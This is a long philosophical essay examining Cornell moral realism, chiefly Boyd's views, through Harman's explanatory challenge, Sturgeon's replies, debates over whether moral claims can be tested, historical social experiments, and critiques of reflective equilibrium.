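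Boyd cites no experiments for this claim, and the evidence only partly supports it. In 2008, Abigail Marsh and James Blair combined the results of many studies and found that antisocial people were worse than others at recognising fear in faces. They had much less trouble with most other expressions. If these people tend to lack sympathy, they also lack some of the ability to read others, but not most of it.

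Sympathy can also mislead people who have plenty of it. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked white American medical students and junior doctors to rate the pain of a black patient and a white patient with similar injuries. About half held at least one false belief about racial differences, such as that black people have thicker skin. Those who did rated the black patient's pain lower and recommended less accurate treatment. This supports Boyd's view that sympathy depends on theory. It also suggests a remedy, because measurement can correct false beliefs like the one about skin.

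### Harman's challenge

Harman grants that people can observe that something is wrong. He asks us to imagine turning a corner and seeing children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You do not have to work anything out, he writes, because "you can see that it is wrong". He accepts that this observation depends on your moral views, but he holds that every observation depends on some theory. You must know something about children, cats and fire even to see that the children are burning a cat. His challenge concerns what explains your observation.

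He compares you with a physicist looking into a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." His having this thought is evidence for his theory because a good explanation of it includes a proton that made the trail. His training is also part of the explanation, but if it alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

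If you see children burning a cat and think they are doing wrong, then to explain your thought we have to assume that they are burning a cat and that you have certain moral principles, perhaps from your upbringing. Harman sees no need to add that what they are doing really is wrong, so he concludes that your thought is evidence about you and not about right and wrong.

Harman answers the objection that the wrongness of cruelty explains what you observed by separating two meanings of "observation". It can mean what you observed, that the act was wrong, or the event of your observing it. The principle that it is wrong to cause needless suffering may explain why the act was wrong, but it does not seem to explain why you had the thought. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. In ethics this chain seems to break,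 because the wrongness of the act has no effect on your eyes. Even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, it was their belief that it was wrong that moved them.

Harman also contrasts ethics with mathematics. Numbers do not affect our eyes, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. Nobody seems to need moral principles to explain observations.

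Gilbert Harman argues that moral facts do not seem to help explain our observations, but he does not immediately conclude that there are none. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we can have evidence for them because they are really claims about many individuals. Moral facts could be legitimate in the same way if they consisted of facts that do explain observations.

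### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, Boyd's colleague at Cornell, replied in *Moral explanations* (1985) that people often use moral facts to explain things. According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he rejects Harman's claim that the cat and the proton are different cases. His best-known example is Hitler. We believe Hitler was morally depraved because of what he did, and he did those things partly because he was depraved, so his depravity helps to explain our belief.

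Another example comes from the historian Bernard DeVoto. In the winter of 1846–47, snow trapped a group of emigrants known as the Donner Party in the mountains of California. Selim Woodworth, a young naval officer, took charge of a relief expedition but did very little to help them. DeVoto concluded that Woodworth was "just no damned good". Sturgeon thinks the natural explanation of DeVoto's opinion is that Woodworth was no good, that his behaviour showed it, and that DeVoto knew how he had behaved.

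Harman must mean that moral facts do not improve the explanation of moral beliefs. He cannot mean only that we can explain those beliefs without mentioning moral facts. As the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out, that would count equally against physical facts, since with enough ingenuity we could explain the physicist's thought without mentioning protons.

Sturgeon tests whether a fact is relevant to an event by asking whether the event would have happened without it. The colour of a man's tie is irrelevant to his missing a train if he would have missed it in any tie. By this test, Hitler's depravity is relevant to our belief that he was depraved, because if he had not been depraved, he would not have done what he did, and we would not have thought him depraved.

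The same test works for the cat. Two acts that are alike in every other way must also be alike in whether they are wrong. Philosophers say that moral properties "supervene" on other properties. So if the children's act had not been wrong, something else about it would have been different too. For example, the cat might already have been dead and the children might have been cremating it. If you had seen this, you would probably not have thought the act wrong. If you had been too far away to tell, your mistake would have been like that of a physicist who takes a scratch on the glass for a trail.

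A defender of Harman will reply that you would be horrified to see the children burning a live cat for fun even if there were in fact nothing wrong with it. Sturgeon answers that we can treat the physicist in the same way. If there were no protons and something else made the trails, the physicist, with his training, would still think, "There goes a proton." In both cases we have imagined that the observer's background theory is false and noticed that the observer would still believe it. If this is a reason for scepticism about ethics, it is also a reason for scepticism about physics.

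This is the best part of Sturgeon's reply, because it shows that Harman cannot establish his contrast by comparing two isolated observations, though it does not show that the cases are alike in every way. If physicists were wrong about protons, they would expect the mistake to show up elsewhere, for example in how sharply trails bend near a magnet. It is much harder to say where a mistake about cruelty would show up.

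### Does the wrongness do any work?

In a 1986 paper, Harman objected that Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties* (2017), summarise his point as a demand to explain why the belief depends on the moral fact. The demand is reasonable, because one thing can depend on another in Sturgeon's sense without being explained by it. If the smoke alarm had stayed silent, the toast would not have been burnt, but the alarm did not burn the toast. In the same way, the children's cruelty might make their act wrong and also make you think it wrong, without the wrongness itself contributing to your belief.

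Sturgeon replied in the same year that moral facts get their causal powers from the facts on which they supervene. He compared moral facts to pain. A runner stops because her ankle hurts, and the pain stops her through the state of her nervous system. Oliveira and Perrine describe a further advantage that Cornell realists claim for such explanations. People in pain are not all in the same physical state, so without the idea of pain we could not see what they have in common or predict that this runner will stop. Similarly, a man may have cheated his sister, starved his dog and let a colleague take the blame for his mistake. Someone who sees that he has a bad character can predict how he will behave as a trustee, even if he has never been one.

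The comparison is most convincing for words such as "cruel", which both describe and condemn people. Brendan Cline (2017) points out that the most persuasive moral explanations use these "thick" concepts, as philosophers call them, and that recent work suggests they may not be evaluative in meaning. If so, Hitler's hatreds and his indifference to suffering explain what he did, and our condemnation adds nothing to the explanation. A Cornell realist can reply that moral facts are natural facts, so it is no objection that hatred and indifference explain his actions. But this reply assumes that being depraved consists in having such traits, which is part of what Harman wants explained.

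A fact can also pass Sturgeon's test and still depend on opinion. Kurth (2012), in *What do our critical practices say about the nature of morality?*, argues that talk about fashion allows for error, improvement and explanation much as moral talk does. A teenager may believe that her father's jeans are unfashionable because it is true, and if they had been in fashion, she would have known. Yet what is fashionable depends on what people think. Boyd has an answer, but it comes from his theory of goodness and not from Sturgeon's test. On that theory, goodness depends on facts such as whether a man is lonely, which his neighbours' opinions do not settle.

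Sinclair (2012) doubts that moral explanations favour realism. Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe a special kind of fact, and he argues that they can accept moral explanations without treating them as second-rate. He relies on programme explanations, which cite a general condition that ensures that some cause or other will be present. For instance, we can explain why a flask cracked by saying that the water in it was boiling, although the impact of particular molecules broke the glass. If Sinclair is right, an expressivist can agree with what Sturgeon says about Hitler.

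### Does moral knowledge resemble scientific knowledge?

Oliveira and Perrine grant that moral properties appear in useful explanations, but argue that this is not enough to make them natural properties. They think scientific explanations have authority because a community of researchers checks them and aims at precision and consistency. Ordinary explanations, including moral ones, mostly have other aims, such as being easy to understand. Pain is different because biologists and psychologists use it in their explanations. This is a fair criticism of Sturgeon's examples, since researchers have not tested the hypothesis that Woodworth was no good. It is less damaging to Boyd, whose observations can include findings such as Anand's.

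Critics also claim that discoveries about the world do not lead to moral breakthroughs. Opposition to slavery, the civil rights movement and resistance to factory farming did not come from scientists, and no moral breakthrough followed from the theory of evolution or general relativity. But if morality concerns human needs, we should look for its connections to science in medicine and psychology, where we can find some. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which experts could not tell thirty gay men from thirty straight men by their personality tests. Her work helped persuade the American Psychiatric Association to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, which removed one reason people had given for condemning it.

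Oliveira and Perrine could reply that Hooker corrected a factual belief and left people's moral principles as they were. They make a similar point about envy. A psychologist might confirm that some people are disposed to feel inferior when others outdo them, and still deny that these people have any moral failing. She would then have detected the disposition without detecting anything moral. This argument is inconclusive against Boyd. If goodness is the cluster of satisfied needs, someone who sees those needs met has observed part of what goodness is, whether or not she would call it that, just as people saw water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H₂O.

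Elizabeth Tropman argued in 2012 that comparing moral knowledge with scientific knowledge hurts moral realism more than it helps. Long (2013), in *In Defence of Cornell Realism*, replied that she attacks a straw man in one argument, and that in the other she misdescribes the Cornell realists' theory of knowledge and begs the question. She answered him in *Why Cornell Moral Realism Cannot Provide an Adequate Account of Moral Knowledge* (2014). The dispute depends largely on how closely moral knowledge has to resemble scientific knowledge. Ravish and Sirola think a shared method is enough, but Boyd calls the analogy between the growth of scientific and moral knowledge "very nearly exact", which gives critics reason to look for differences.

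Tropman has also questioned whether realists must meet Harman's demand, and suggests that we may be entitled to believe in moral facts that explain no natural facts. Tilley (2020) criticises this response in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*. Boyd could not use it even if it succeeded, because on his account people learn about goodness from its effects.

### What people can observe

Harman's challenge is much easier to answer when it concerns people's welfare rather than the wrongness of an act. Suppose a man visits his aunt in a care home and decides it is a bad place for her. He thinks so because she has bedsores and nobody has talked to her since Sunday. If Boyd is right about goodness, these facts are part of what makes the home bad, so the home's badness helps explain his belief. Harman left room for this sort of case when he wrote about the average American. The visit is good evidence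 about the home, better than the man's upbringing alone could provide.

A visitor to care homes could not find out by observation that goodness consists in meeting people's needs. Lenman presses this point against Boyd. He argues that once we have decided which natural property goodness is, we can use the human sciences to learn how to bring it about. Observation can inform that decision, but he does not expect it to settle the matter. Another visitor, who thinks that his aunt should accept suffering as God's will, could see the same bedsores as the first and disagree about their moral significance. In *Controversies on Cornell Realism*, Hung similarly holds that we must distinguish normative ethics from empirical science to assess Cornell realism, though he thinks that some of the arguments of Tropman and of Oliveira and Perrine fail to refute it.

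Boyd has a good case that observation corrects beliefs about what helps and harms people, which make up much of everyday moral thinking. Harman's doubt still applies to beliefs that such observation does not test, such as that a doctor may not secretly kill the man in Room 306, or that a stranger's pain matters as much as one's own. Boyd can reply that chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained many other observations, not because they could see it by looking at water. To support his account of goodness in the same way, he would have to show that it explains things that rival accounts do not.

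## Can moral claims be tested?

Once chemists supposed that water was H₂O, they could predict that an electric current splitting it would release twice as much hydrogen as oxygen by volume, and it does. According to the second half of the standard objection, nobody can derive such predictions from a moral claim. A nurse who thinks it wrong to lie to dying patients seems to expect the same things to happen as a colleague who thinks it right.

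### Ayer and Quine

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a sentence states a fact only if some possible observation would count for or against it, and he thought moral sentences failed this requirement. On his view, someone who says "You stole that money" and adds that stealing it was wrong states no further fact. He compared the addition to saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror.

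Ayer saw that moral sentences would be easy to test if "wrong" simply meant "causing more pain than pleasure". He rejected such definitions because people can say without contradiction that some pleasant things are bad. This argument does not work against Boyd, who thinks people have to discover what goodness is, as they discovered that water is H₂O.

W. V. Quine, the American philosopher, did not think that every sentence could be tested on its own, but he agreed that ethics was worse off than science. In "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978) he wrote of the "methodological infirmity" of ethics. A meteorologist who forecasts frost can check the temperature that night, which does not depend on her theory. A man who thinks lying is always wrong can watch his sister lie to spare a friend's feelings, but he can judge the lie only by the moral standards he already has. Quine concluded that scientists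 have some claim to describe the world correctly, while moralists can only hope that their standards will agree with one another.

Ayer thought that observation had no bearing on moral claims. Quine's objection is milder and harder to answer, because he accepts that people can observe moral and immoral acts and denies only that they can use these observations as an independent check on moral claims.

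### Testing claims in groups

The usual reply starts from the French physicist Pierre Duhem's 1906 argument that a physicist can never test a hypothesis alone. She must add further claims, called auxiliary assumptions, before she can predict anything observable. If the prediction fails, she knows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in another assumption used to make the prediction. In the 1840s Uranus was not in the position astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet near enough to affect its orbit. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury was also slightly off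 course, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravitation, so this time the fault lay in Newton's law.

Nicholas Sturgeon, in *Moral explanations*, and David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), argue that moral claims, like Newton's law, yield predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. The moral case in the table is Brink's.

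| | Astronomy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Newton's law of gravitation | Good people keep their promises even at great cost to themselves |
| Auxiliary assumption | Only the Sun and the known planets noticeably affect Uranus | Zenobia is a good person |
| Prediction | Uranus will follow a certain path | Zenobia will keep her promise to Zelda, although it will cost her a great deal |

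If Zenobia breaks a costly promise, either good people sometimes break such promises or she is not as good as we thought. Brink stipulates that our reasons for thinking her good must not include how she has treated promises. If we have plenty of other evidence of her goodness, we should start to doubt that good people always keep costly promises.

### Zangwill's objection

Lenman reports a reply to Sturgeon and Brink from the British philosopher Nick Zangwill. Zangwill agrees that moral claims pass this test but points out that "all manner of garbage" passes it too. For example, the claim that Saturn governs people's moods predicts nothing on its own, but if we add that people whose moods Saturn governs sneeze on Tuesdays, we can predict sneezes.

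Ayer had already met this problem with his 1936 test, which counted a statement as testable if some observation followed from it together with other premises, but not from those premises alone. In 1946 he conceded that this let in every statement. His example was "the Absolute is lazy", a parody of philosophers who used "the Absolute" for ultimate reality. Together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this page is white", it implies that this page is white. Ayer then required the other premises to be independently testable, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new rule still let in almost any statement.

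Zangwill therefore also requires, beyond the logical demand, that the evidence for the auxiliary assumption be adequately independent of the claim under test. He takes this requirement from the philosophers of science Ian Hacking, Philip Kitcher and Peter Kosso. The evidence for Le Verrier's unknown planet met it, because Galle could see Neptune through a telescope without first deciding whether Newton was right. Zangwill thinks moral claims do not meet it.

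A calculation shows why independence matters. In this example, half of all people are good, and half keep costly promises. Hypothesis H is that the good people are the ones who keep costly promises. If H is false, goodness and promise-keeping are unrelated, so only half of the good people keep costly promises. We also assume that anyone who keeps one costly promise keeps them all. Before the test, we think H is as likely to be true as false.

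In one version, Zenobia's colleagues, who know nothing about her promises, tell us that she is kind and fair. Their report makes us 90 per cent sure that she is good, whether or not H is true. The chance that she will keep her promise to Zelda is then 90 per cent if H is true and 50 per cent if it is false. If she keeps it, the probability of H rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 per cent. If she breaks it, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 17 per cent.

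In the other version, we know only that Zenobia kept a promise last year at some sacrifice to herself. If H is true, this proves that she is good, but if H is false, it is no sign of goodness. So our only reason for thinking her good depends on H. We can still deduce from H that she will keep her promise to Zelda, and she does. But since people are consistent, she would have kept it even if H were false, so the probability of H stays at 50 per cent. It would stay there even if ten people like her kept their promises, whereas ten people like the Zenobia of the first version doing so would raise it above 99 per cent.

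A good test can rely in part on the claim it tests, as long as we would expect a different result if the claim were false. Joule and Thomson used ordinary thermometers to measure the faults of ordinary thermometers, and their experiment was still a good one because the air leaving the plug might not have cooled.

Some moral claims do badly by this standard. Sturgeon's example is the claim that an act is wrong if and only if some alternative would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Combined with the auxiliary assumption that it is always wrong to kill a human being deliberately, this claim implies that deliberate killing always produces a worse balance than some alternative. But a philosopher who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter has no reason to accept the assumption until he has checked how killings affect pleasure and pain, which is what he was supposed to predict.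 Other people may condemn killing on other grounds, but he cannot rely on their judgment without giving up his view that no other grounds exist.

Brink's example is better because we recognise good people by several signs, and can use some of them to predict others. Chemists can likewise identify water by its boiling point, then test whether it expands when it freezes. Boyd's theory also allows such predictions. If goodness is a cluster of mutually supporting goods, we can find a village whose people are healthy and have close friends, and predict that they also run their own affairs and help their neighbours.

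Such tests still rely on some moral assumption. Zenobia's colleagues took kindness and fairness to be signs of goodness. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, Sturgeon acknowledges that his argument about Hitler relied on the moral assumption that only a depraved person would start a world war and order the extermination of millions. Realists can reply that Galle also relied on physics when he trusted his telescope, and that scientists require a test's assumptions to be independent only of the claim being tested, not of their whole subject.

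I think this reply meets Zangwill's demand as he states it, but it does not show that the tests concern goodness. An aristocratic society might call people "good" if they come from noble families. Its members could predict that good people ride well, confirm this using independent records of birth, and so learn something about nobles. A successful prediction can show that a classification is useful for making predictions, but someone who doubts that nobles are good will doubt it as much as before.

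### Reasoning from morals to facts

If moral claims yield predictions, someone who is sure of a moral claim should be able to use it to find out what happens in the world, as astronomers used Newton's law to find a planet. Yet it would be absurd for Sturgeon's utilitarian to conclude, without looking at a single case, that no killing has ever produced the best available balance of pleasure. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, observes that our moral convictions do not seem able to count as evidence against conflicting scientific claims. Moral anti-realists can explain this by saying that moral talk is not a trustworthy source of objective truths. Realists who think moral claims are testable need another explanation.

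Diggin, in *Ethical Evidence*, argues that it is not always absurd to infer a factual claim from a moral one. When he was looking after two children, one came in from the kitchen and complained that the other had cut the cake unfairly, and Diggin inferred that the pieces were unequal. He draws on the common view that one claim is evidence for another if it makes the other more probable, and unequal pieces are more probable if the cut was unfair. He does not defend wishful thinking, because something is not generally more probable just because it would be good.

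The utilitarian's inference is worse than Diggin's because nobody has told the utilitarian anything about the killings, whereas Diggin could rely on Emily, who had seen the cake. Diggin emphasizes testimony because it can justify someone's belief that the cut was unfair before he knows anything about the sizes of the pieces.

The cake is still a poor example of testing a moral principle. If Diggin had found two equal pieces, he would probably have decided that Emily was mistaken or had wanted more than half. He would hardly have given up the principle that equal shares are fair. People can learn facts from one another's moral remarks, as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer, without testing the principles behind the remarks.

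### History as a source of experiments

Boyd expects the evidence that could count against moral beliefs to come from political and social history. He calls much of our moral knowledge "genuinely experimental", although nobody sets up the experiments deliberately. He admits that they are "messy" and that class interests distort how people interpret them. When he wrote that the first socialist societies were beginning to provide the data on equality, he was proposing an experiment of this kind. We can set it out as Duhem would.

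The claim under test is that state ownership and more equal incomes promote human goods. Germany came closest to a controlled trial. From 1949, West Germany had private ownership and free elections, while East Germany had state ownership and a single ruling party. If the claim is true and the two populations were otherwise alike, East Germans should have ended up better off than West Germans. When the states reunited in 1990, East German workers produced less than half as much as West German workers, and East Germans died about three years younger on average.

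Defenders of socialism can reject the assumption that the populations of East and West Germany were otherwise alike. The Soviet Union took factories from the East as reparations, while the United States gave aid to the West. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the regions which became East Germany already had more working-class people and fewer churchgoers before the war. They also note that about a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. These are respectable excuses because historians can check them in old records without taking a view on socialism. Saying that East Germany was not really socialist would not be a respectable excuse if the only reason for saying so were that it failed.

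Boyd has an excuse for East Germany, since he lists both political democracy and egalitarian social relations among the mechanisms that hold human goods together. If each needs the other, equality without free elections should do badly, so East Germany is not evidence against equality with free elections. To keep this from being an excuse like Vulcan, the planet astronomers proposed to explain Mercury's orbit but never found, he needs evidence from other places that democracy and equality each make a difference.

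Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), published a year after Boyd's essay, offers evidence relevant to moral claims by comparing China with India. Both countries were very poor in the late 1940s. Between 1958 and 1961, a famine in China killed as many as 30 million people. Drèze and Sen argued that it lasted so long partly because China had no opposition parties or free press to force the government to change its policies. India had both, and has had no famine on that scale since independence. But China had also spread basic health care and food more widely, so in ordinary years its people were much less likely to die young. With China's death rates, India would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths each year. At that rate, India's extra deaths over eight years exceeded those of the Chinese famine.

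This evidence is more useful to Boyd than a verdict on socialism as a whole because it concerns particular mechanisms. But it compares only two countries, which differed in many ways, and a critic could reasonably ask for far more comparisons before being convinced.

Unlike most medical trials, social experiments can also change the standards by which people judge the results. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think the state should provide for people's welfare. They attributed the difference largely to life under communism and estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear. So if former East Germans say their old society was good in some ways, they may have learned something about human needs, or they may have come to want what it provided. Death rates are better evidence here because a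 government can't lower them by teaching people to admire it.

A failed experiment of this kind could refute a claim about what state ownership does, but not Boyd's theory that goodness is the cluster of human goods, because we need a standard like that to call the experiment a failure. People who called East Germany a failure, for example, were counting short lives, shortages and fear of the police against it.

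A successful experiment would not settle a moral question either. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that taxing people's earnings is on a par with forced labour. He could have accepted that high taxes made a whole country healthier and friendlier, and still thought them unjust.

### Whether goodness is the cluster

People can test whether a policy promotes human goods, even if this is difficult to do well, but it is much less clear that they can test Boyd's claim that moral goodness consists in those goods.

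Lenman approaches this second question through the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who argues in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. Harris compares ethics to medicine. Doctors do not have to prove that health is worth having before they study how to restore it, and he thinks a science of morality can likewise take the value of well-being for granted. Lenman replies with a doctor who wants to redefine medicine as maximising the number of cancer cells in the world. Everyone would ignore him, but we can explain this by saying that we care about health and he does not, without adding that there is an objective truth about the proper goal of medicine.

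Lenman finds Boyd's view far more thoughtful than Harris's but thinks the same gap remains. Goodness might be Boyd's cluster, or the experience of beauty and close friendship, as the philosopher G. E. Moore thought, or simply pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham thought. Suppose a town closes its concert hall and spends the money on free television, and a survey finds that people enjoy their evenings more but go out less. A follower of Bentham will call this an improvement, a follower of Moore will call it a loss, and a follower of Boyd will want to know how it has affected people's friendships and health. All three can accept the survey's findings, and a bigger survey would not settle their disagreement.

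Observation still matters to the choice between these theories, since Boyd's would be false if human goods did not support one another. But Moore and Bentham could both accept that these goods support one another, and regard this as a fortunate fact about how to obtain beauty, friendship or pleasure.

Boyd can make the question more empirical than Lenman allows. On his theory of reference, "good" refers to whatever has causally regulated people's use of the word, and we can investigate what that is. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing things fairly. In 961 of the 962 cases where the records showed whether people thought such behaviour good or bad, they thought it good.

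This supports Boyd's claim that people everywhere connect goodness with human benefit. However, the seven kinds of behaviour also include bravery and deference to superiors, which can serve a king or a war party at other people's expense. The results therefore fit the theory that "good" refers to whatever holds a particular group together at least as well as they fit Boyd's theory that goodness concerns the needs of people generally. To decide between the two, researchers would need to look at cases where something benefits the group but not people generally, such as raids on neighbours.

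Even a complete theory of what "good" refers to would leave people free to ask why they should pursue it. Boyd says in the first part of "Finite Beings, Finite Goods" (2003) that theories of the good guide action only hypothetically, just as theories of chemical kinds do. A theory of the good tells people how to classify things if they want to achieve the aims of moral practice.

A politician who cares about people's needs could use Boyd's theory to decide which policies to count as good, but the theory would not give an indifferent politician a reason to care. Chemistry does not give people aims either. The Black Prince's Ruby, the large red stone at the front of Britain's Imperial State Crown, is a spinel, which contains magnesium as well as the aluminium and oxygen that make up a ruby. A chemist who wants to predict how it will behave when heated should not class it with rubies, but a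 jeweller who wants a stone to match a red necklace may.

Lenman objects that there are many possible aims, and that each calls for a different way of classifying acts. He compares Boyd's account with Bernard Williams's discussion of "hypertraditional" societies, whose members never question the moral words they use. Villagers in such a society may all agree about which acts are dishonourable, and Williams allows that they know this. But they can know it without knowing whether it is best to live by their idea of honour. Someone who asks that question is questioning the village's way of classifying acts, so it does not help to tell her that she should adopt it if she wants what the village wants.

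The philosopher Robert Adams had raised a similar worry, that Boyd's naturalism leaves too little room to criticize whatever we now call good. Boyd replied that it is one task to investigate what moral goodness is and another to "satisfy ourselves" that we actually admire the things "good" refers to. Lenman notes that Boyd says little about how to do the second, and thinks it sounds much like the constructivism Boyd wanted to avoid, since it seems to base the choice of aims on our own attitudes.

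Boyd could reply that chemists also choose their aims, and nobody concludes from this that they construct the elements. The reply is sound, but people expect more of ethics than of chemistry. A chemist who stops caring how substances behave has given up chemistry. Nozick did not care about promoting Boyd's cluster, but he had not given up ethics, and he would have said that Boyd was wrong about it. Boyd needs to be able to say the same of Nozick, because he holds that people with different moral theories disagree about a single subject. Boyd could argue from something Nozick valued, such as people's control over their own lives, which is also on Boyd's list of goods. But evidence that taxes give poor people more control over their lives would not have persuaded Nozick, because he thought that nobody may take one person's earnings to make another freer.

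## Can moral reasoning correct its own starting errors?

Nobody can test a moral belief without relying on other moral beliefs, so if people's first ones were bad enough, their tests might never expose the mistakes, even if they reasoned correctly. Boyd accepts this, so his argument needs the historical premise that people's early moral beliefs were good enough to build on.

### Boyd's case for a good start

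Under Boyd's theory of goodness, the question is whether people have understood their needs and capacities well enough, at least since the Greeks began writing moral philosophy, to learn from new evidence and give up some of their earlier views. He thinks this amounts to asking whether human beings can study themselves empirically, and that they plainly can, though with difficulty.

Boyd adds that ethics depended less on luck at its start than chemistry did. The chemists' idea that matter consists of particles was a lucky guess, but it is hardly surprising that people can recognise many of their own and one another's needs. A mother who could not tell when her baby was hungry would have been less likely to raise it. Boyd concludes that people's first beliefs about what is good for them may have been knowledge, because reliable abilities produced them. He thinks that moral knowledge is easier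 to explain than scientific knowledge.

Research on young children gives Boyd some support, though he cites no experiments here. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop a clothes peg while hanging up washing, then try and fail to reach it. Of 24 children aged eighteen months, 22 helped with at least one task of this kind. They helped much less when the adult had thrown the peg down on purpose. The children could evidently tell what someone else was trying to do, which is a modest version of the ability Boyd has in mind.

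Adults have still been wrong about important needs. In 1928 the psychologist John B. Watson advised parents never to hug and kiss their children. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared a foundling home, where nurses kept the babies clean and well fed but had little time to hold them, with a prison nursery, where mothers looked after their own babies. Within two years 34 of the 91 foundlings had died, but none of the nursery babies had. The two groups differed in other ways, but better evidence came from Bucharest, where in 2000 researchers chose by lot which of 136 young children in institutions would go to foster families. The fostered children later did better on intelligence tests.

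Boyd expects correction to work this way. The foundling home's staff already believed, correctly, that babies need food and warmth and that it is terrible when they die. Those beliefs gave people a reason to look for what was wrong, and observation showed them what they had left out.

But people can recognise a need without believing that it matters. A jailer who stops a prisoner's food to make him talk knows that people need to eat. He understands something about human good, as Boyd defines it, but his beliefs about how to treat prisoners may still be dreadful. So Boyd's evidence that people started with fairly good psychology does not show that their ethics was fairly good too.

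### Religious morality

Boyd considers the objection that most people have probably always based morality on God's will, so if goodness is a natural property, most people have been badly wrong about it. He agrees that they have been wrong in this respect, but compares them with biologists before Darwin. Nearly all of those biologists thought that God had designed each plant and animal, yet they built up the knowledge of anatomy and behaviour that Darwin used. Similarly, people who thought that God commanded them to feed the hungry were right that hungry people need food. Boyd also points out that we hardly count a religious doctrine as a theory of moral goodness unless it addresses human well-being.

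The comparison works best where religion did not affect people's judgements about human needs. An anatomist who believed in design would find the same valves in a heart as one who did not. But religious beliefs have often changed moral verdicts. In the 1270s Thomas Aquinas argued that if princes may justly put forgers to death, they have even more reason to execute heretics, because money only supports life on earth, while faith gives life to the soul. He reached this terrible conclusion by reasoning consistently from his beliefs about souls and a judgement about forgers that his contemporaries shared.

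Many rulers also persecuted heretics because they believed that a country with several religions would fall apart. Experience could test this belief. The Dutch Republic let people of different faiths live together, and William Temple, a former English ambassador there, described in 1673 how peacefully they did so and how well the country prospered. Nobody could make a similar observation about what happens to heretics' souls. Boyd can therefore explain how people corrected the belief about countries falling apart, but if the belief about souls is also mistaken, his account offers no comparably direct way to find that out.

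### Consistent but wrong

Aquinas's argument illustrates an old complaint against reflective equilibrium. If a method only makes beliefs fit together, it may preserve bad beliefs or even spread them.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs more coherent gives us no reason to think them true unless some of them were already credible for another reason. A novelist who removes the contradictions from her plot does not make the events more likely to have happened. Observation reports have this independent credibility, but Brandt thought nobody had shown that moral convictions do. He proposed starting instead from people's desires and asking which of them would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly considered all the relevant facts.

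The Australian philosopher Peter Singer had gone further in 1974, suggesting that our judgements about particular cases may come from abandoned religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that once helped a group to survive. If so, he argued, we should ignore them and start again from moral axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible. But upbringing can also make an axiom seem self-evident. Aquinas, for example, would probably have found it evident that the soul matters more than money.

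Norman Daniels, who did much to develop reflective equilibrium after Rawls, replied to such critics in 1979. We trust people's reports of what they see partly because we can explain why those reports are usually right. Daniels argued that we do not yet have such an explanation for moral judgements, but that this does not show we never could. Boyd tries to provide one with his account of how people recognise one another's needs.

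Daniels also required that background theories have some support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the independence constraint. Suppose a man in 1910 thinks women should not vote, and defends this by saying they cannot understand politics. If his only reason for believing his theory is that it would justify denying women the vote, it gives no further support to his original opinion. If he has to support the theory separately, he will have to look at what women have written and how they have run schools and charities, and he may find that he was wrong.

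Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe a harder case in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagine someone who is confident, on calm reflection and with nothing to gain, that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. He could adjust his principles and other judgements until they all fitted this belief, but it would surely still be unreasonable for him to hold it. A defender of the method could avoid this result by letting people start only from judgements they are justified in holding. But then the important part of the justification would come from whatever justifies those judgements, not from reflective equilibrium.

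Defenders usually reject such a restriction because they think people should work out what counts as a justified belief during reflection, not before it. Rawls did exclude judgements that people make with little confidence, but that rule would not exclude the killer's judgements, and it could exclude better ones. The encyclopedia describes a man with far-right commitments who has a faint, uncertain sense that equality and liberty matter too. If he sets aside every judgement he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

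On Boyd's account, a method is reliable only if the beliefs that guide it are roughly true, and the killer's are not. Boyd therefore does not have to show that the killer's beliefs are unreasonable by the killer's own standards. This answers Kelly and McGrath, but it also concedes Brandt's main point. Whether our own moral reasoning is reliable depends on whether our starting beliefs were much closer to the truth than the killer's, and we cannot tell this just from how well they fit together.

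### Discarded moral beliefs

The history of moral opinion gives some reason to fear that the moral beliefs people started from were not approximately true. Aristotle thought that the law should forbid parents to bring up deformed children. Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every past society has committed serious wrongs that most of its members did not recognise, so ours is probably doing so too. His argument resembles Laudan's argument about discarded scientific theories.

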